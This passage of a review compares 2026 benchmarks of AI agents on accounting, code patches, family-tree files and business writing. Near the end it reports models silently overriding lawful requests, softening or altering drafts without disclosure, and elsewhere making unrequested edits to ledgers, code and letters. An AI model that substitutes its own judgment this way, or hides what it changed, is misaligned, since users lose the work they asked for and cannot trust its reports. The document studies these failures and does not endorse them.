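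AccountingBench covers a single company and models from 2025, so it can't show how far current models would drift, or how much of the drift was specific to that company. Penrose also has a commercial interest, because it works on automating accounting, and specialised products look necessary when general-purpose models fail the test.

The same caution applies to other vendors' tests. Public Accountant reports that Digits, which sells AI bookkeeping, tried 19 models on 17,792 real transactions from more than 100 small businesses. No general-purpose model put more than 70% of them in the right category, and Digits' own system did better. ERP News reports that in a 2026 test by another vendor, DualEntry, models were over 90% accurate on categories and journal entries but did much worse on the month-end close. The two tests used different data, so the rise from 70% to 90% may not be progress.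 The drop at the month-end close agrees with Penrose's result, because a close depends on many entries being right together.

None of these tests includes an accountant who reviews the model's work. Public Accountant also describes a Stanford and MIT study of firms where accountants used AI bookkeeping tools. The accountants closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner on average, and quality didn't fall.

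### Accounting tasks with an answer key

The best evidence on more recent models comes from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). It uses ten invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month, with an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDF files. Each company has 16 tasks, such as reconciling two accounts or working out what the company owes for services it hasn't yet paid for. The model has to find the files it needs, about seven or eight per task.

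Accountants wrote the tasks, the reference answers and the marking criteria. Each criterion is a single fact or judgment that the answer must contain, and a task has 13.7 of them on average. A language model marks the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of the 1,687 criteria they had also marked.

The results from July 2026 depend heavily on how strict the measure is:

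| Measure | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% |
| All criteria met in at least one of eight runs | Muse Spark 1.1 | 21.5% |
| All criteria met in all eight runs | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.6% |

The last figure amounts to about four of the 160 tasks. On 93 of the tasks, no model reached a full solution in any run. Small risks of error add up over so many criteria, so even a good model rarely gives a perfect answer.

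The scores are also low by design, because Benchek and colleagues kept companies whose tasks three earlier models had done badly on. The 56.4% score therefore isn't an estimate of how much ordinary accounting work a model can do. Mercor, which ran the project, supplies AI developers with training data and tests made by experts. Its partner Ramp sells finance software.

In one practice task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to check the costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of its clients. Costs that the firm can recover should be recorded as money owed to it, not as expenses, but the firm had recorded $23,500 in recoverable fees for outside lawyers as an expense. The model found that the list of recoverable costs and the matching account both stood at zero, reported that they agreed, and suggested relabelling three small items worth $2,950. The two zeros agreed because the same costs were missing from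 both, much as a ledger still balances after a model has changed both amounts of an entry. The model had not opened the document that made the fees recoverable. Its answer missed the error that the task was about and met 11 of 24 criteria.

Benchek and colleagues had a language model classify 74 failures by the three best models. Between 59% and 79% of each model's failures were reasoning errors, and none involved tool use. The models typically found the right documents, and often the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule. For example, Claude Fable 5 mistook a programme director's report for a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

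Ramp's more elaborate harness raised scores by only 1.2 points on average across eight models. That fits the explanation that tools didn't help on DELEGATE-52 because the damaging mistakes are wrong decisions. The sample of failures is small, though, and includes only low-scoring runs.

A larger budget helped some models far more than the harness did. When Benchek and colleagues raised the limit from $1 to $50 per task, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 11.8% to 55.2%, at an average cost of $32.36 per run. Muse Spark 1.1 scored within four points of that for $5.25.

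The marking is the main gap for anyone who cares about what happens to the ledger itself. Every task requires a message as its output, and the marking model is given that message but not the steps that led to it. In the 26 tasks that require posting or updating transactions, the tested model could therefore damage an unrelated entry and still get full marks.

*FinBalance*, another 2026 benchmark, checks the bookkeeping more directly. A model reads invented source documents, writes the journal entries and draws up a balance sheet. One measure compares that balance sheet with the correct one. The other uses an ordinary program to apply the model's entries to the opening balances, then checks the resulting balance sheet. If the program's balance sheet is right but the model's is wrong, the model made a mistake in adding up the entries. The best of six models got 46% of balance sheets exactly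 right.

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes, so it would be the same if a model entered train tickets as office costs. Finding that error requires comparing the entries themselves, which *FinBalance* can do because its program also computes the expected ones. Its documents are synthetic, however. *Finch* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real companies' working files, including Enron's, which are probably less orderly.

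### Undoing a program's changes one by one

In software, a test can show whether an agent did more than the job required. Hu and two Microsoft colleagues, Aakash Goel and Benjamin Steenhoek, studied 7,660 runs in which one of 18 models produced a patch that passed the tests for its task. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in Python projects, and the rest from DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in five programming languages.

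Their method splits a patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. It undoes one block, reruns the task's tests, puts the block back and moves on to the next. If the tests fail without a block, the block was needed; otherwise, it counts as unneeded.

Suppose someone reports that `invoice_total` fails when a price is text instead of a number. An agent adds a line that converts the price, and another that returns zero if the tax rate is negative. The test for the reported fault fails without the first line, but all the tests still pass when only the second is removed, so the second line is unneeded. It also does harm, because an invoice with a tax rate mistyped as negative now totals zero.

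On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. Across all patches combined, the method flagged 3,753 of 14,591 blocks, or about 26%. This figure is higher because the average counts every patch equally, and large patches contain a larger share of unneeded code. When the researchers ran further inputs through the unneeded code, 89% of the blocks changed what the program did, for example by hiding an error message.

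Developers' patches also contain code that the tests don't require. By the same measure, 88.7% of the code in agents' patches was needed, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. In total, agents changed more than twice as many lines as developers, but most of the extra edits were new tests and documentation.

A stricter check reverses the comparison. It also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, and agents' code then scores 4.5 points lower on necessity than developers'. The check probably favours developers, because it uses their patches as the reference, and it cuts the share of their blocks counted as unneeded from 33% to 3%. The safest reading is that agents and developers are close, and that which ranks higher depends on who defines what was necessary.

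Models that solve more tasks don't write patches with less unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded blocks per task and Claude left 0.34. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code (ρ = −0.59 between success and necessity).

The study leaves out failed runs, in which agents may have done more damage. It also misses errors in needed changes when the tests don't cover the cases where those errors appear. Hu cites a study in which the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

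The idea could work for a ledger. After the model regroups the treasurer's entries, a program could list every other difference between the old and new files, undo each one, and check whether the entries are still in the right groups. If they are still in the right groups after the program changes $42.80 back to $48.20, the request didn't require that change. This would need a test for each kind of request, but not a complete answer key. It would work less well for converting amounts to euros, because that request changes every amount.

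### Extending the same code again and again

Many multi-step programming tests give the agent a clean starting point at each step. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) argues that this hides the damage an agent does to its own later work. It has agents extend their own earlier code step by step. Besides testing whether the program works, it measures at each checkpoint how verbose the code has become and how far its structure has eroded.

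These errors take time to cause problems. If an agent copies the tax calculation into five places instead of reusing `invoice_total`, every invoice is right today, but when the tax rate changes, someone has to find all five copies. A test that only runs the program gives the same result whether the calculation is copied or reused.

*SlopCodeBench* also cites work by Deng and colleagues that chained agents' code across 98 milestones, in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38%. Most models preserved DELEGATE-52's Python files almost perfectly, but the two tests' tasks have little in common. In a growing project, each addition has to fit everything the agent has built so far, and there is no earlier state to return to.

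### Family trees, archives and uncertain dates

Apart from the genealogy files in DELEGATE-52, no published benchmark appears to test whether models can edit a family-tree file safely. Related work tests whether models can extract information from historical sources or reconstruct relationships.

In *If the Sources Could Talk* (2023), historians gave ChatGPT pages from a Spanish-language history of Cuban families and asked for a table of names, relationships, dates and places. ChatGPT handled the Spanish well. The model is long obsolete, but the task shows where a record can go wrong. One passage gives the date of Tomás de Ajuria's baptism, 15 March 1671, but no date of birth. The table has columns for both, so a model could copy the baptism date correctly but enter it as a birth date, which the source doesn't give. The required day-month-year format also leaves no room for approximate dates.

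*Testing stemmata against the evidence* (2026) covers a different kind of family tree, a diagram of which manuscripts descend from which. Scholars group manuscripts that share unusual wordings, since copyists tend to pass these on. Language models received a table of each manuscript's wordings and had to propose the groups. Eight models cited evidence that a program could check against the table. Of their 306 claims, 63% were true of every manuscript named, and 30% were true of only some. A shared wording is also of little use if manuscripts outside the group have it too. Only 125 claims (41%) were true of the whole group and of no other manuscript.

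Genealogists would have the same problem if a model cited a census page for a family of four when the page mentions only two of them. The page exists, so checking that every source is real would not catch the error.

A good test for family-tree files would have to cover more than names and links. Here is a fuller record for Karl Berg:

```
0 @I2@ INDI
1 NAME Karl /Berg/
1 BIRT
2 DATE ABT 1845
2 SOUR @S1@
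3 PAGE 1891 census, age 46
3 QUAY 1
```

ABT means "about". SOUR points to the source for the birth, and QUAY 1 marks it as questionable evidence. If a model changes the date to "1845", it makes an estimate look like a fact. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), a study of how language models rewrite research texts, gives a similar example of "roughly 1.5 percent" becoming "exactly 1.5 percent". It suggests looking for a situation that the original allows and the new version rules out. A birth in 1844 fits "about 1845" and the census, but not "1845".

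To check kinship, a program could list every parent-child and spouse pair before and after the edit. Only pairs the instruction concerns should change. Each source also has to stay attached to the fact it supports. If the edit moves Karl's census page from his birth to his marriage, the file still contains the same sources, but two facts now have the wrong support. Where two sources disagree about a date, both dates should stay in the file unless the user has chosen between them.

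Merging duplicate records of a person would be a demanding test, since a merge can lose any of these details and is hard to reverse. A program could take a real family tree, split one person into two records and divide the facts and links between them. The model would then merge the records, and the original tree would be the correct answer. The model would make only one edit, so a low score couldn't come from a second one. The same method would work for other collections of linked records, such as an archive's catalogue in which one person appears under two spellings.

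### Requests to change only the wording

Prose has no parser to separate content from layout, and a request to polish a text seems to permit small changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise essays that people had written in 2021, before language models were in wide use. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models significantly altered the meaning. In a separate experiment with human writers, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were supposed to answer.

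Changes of this kind can be biased in one direction. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), models drafted business letters and announcements after an earlier conversation had favoured a particular position. Of the 197 texts they delivered, 71 (36%) contained changes nobody had requested. A DeepSeek model made such changes, mostly by adding apologies or conciliatory phrases, in 28 of 29 letters about rehiring someone, but in only one of 15 announcements that a role was closing. An average over both kinds of text would hide how predictable the changes were.

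*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested a broader range of business instructions. It gave each of fifteen models 145 lawful and clear requests, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or updating an internal programming interface, for 2,175 runs in total. A model could suggest changes if it kept them separate from the draft. An error was a silent override, in which the model weakened or altered what the user had asked for without saying so.

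Two Anthropic models overrode the requests most often, Claude Opus 5.5 at 42.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 29.7%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was next at 13.8%, and the average for the 13 other models was 5.8%. In finance and wealth management, the two Claude models overrode 65.4% of requests and the others overrode 6.5%.

AlShikh then challenged 65 of the Claude overrides. In about three-quarters of these cases, the model said it had substituted its own judgment. This is weak evidence about the cause, because models often agree when a user accuses them of something. The large gap between models in the original drafts is better evidence, although its size depends on how one distinguishes an override from ordinary drafting. AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, and so has a commercial interest in how other companies' models handle such work.

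A silent override differs from a copying slip, such as writing $42.80 for $48.20, where nothing suggests that the model treated the new amount as better. A model that softens a payment clause without saying so may be following a tendency that its training encouraged. More careful copying wouldn't prevent that, and a second session with the same model might well approve the softer clause.

### Judging the finished work

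GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both from 2025, measure performance on complete pieces of work. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on the same task, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses real freelance projects, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

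When the two tests came out, the best model in GDPval matched or beat the expert on just under half of the tasks, while the best agent in the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Those models are obsolete, so neither figure describes what AI can do now. But both tests measured AI systems from the same few months, so the gap still shows how much results depend on which work is tested and how it is judged.

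Neither test was designed to measure preservation. An evaluator may prefer a well-organised ledger to an accountant's plainer one without ever comparing its amounts with the receipts. GDPval also includes little bookkeeping, since only five of its 220 public tasks cover accountants and auditors, as Benchek and colleagues point out.

### The same error under different tests

The treasurer's wrong amount, $42.80 in place of $48.20, shows how differently these methods work. Suppose the model has changed it on both lines of the entry, so that the ledger still balances:

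| Method | What it compares the work with | Does the error count? |
|---|---|---|
| DELEGATE-52 | The seed document | Yes, unless the model restores the amount on the way back |
| AccountingBench | An accountant's balances | Yes, but only as a difference of $5.40 in a much larger balance |
| APEX-Accounting | Facts expected in the final message | Only if a criterion depends on that amount |
| Undoing each change | Tests of what the user asked for | Yes, as an unneeded change |
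| GDPval | A human expert's work | Only if the evaluator notices it |

Across these methods, partial success is much more common than complete success. Claude Fable 5 meets more than half of the accounting criteria, yet no model gets even 3% of those tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Models are less reliable when they have to build on their own earlier results, as in AccountingBench and Deng and colleagues' chain of milestones. They also make unrequested changes in ledgers, patches and letters, even when they have done what the user asked.

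The tests rank models differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro led DELEGATE-52 by a wide margin but came eighth of nine on APEX-Accounting. Most of its competitors there were newer, and it was one of the three models used to select difficult tasks, so the two rankings don't directly conflict. Claude Fable 5 came first on the same accounting tasks, while its successor, Fable 5.2, had the second-highest rate of silent overrides in AlShikh's study. Doing the accounting well and leaving the user's terms alone appear to be separate abilities, so a test of one is a poor measure of the other.
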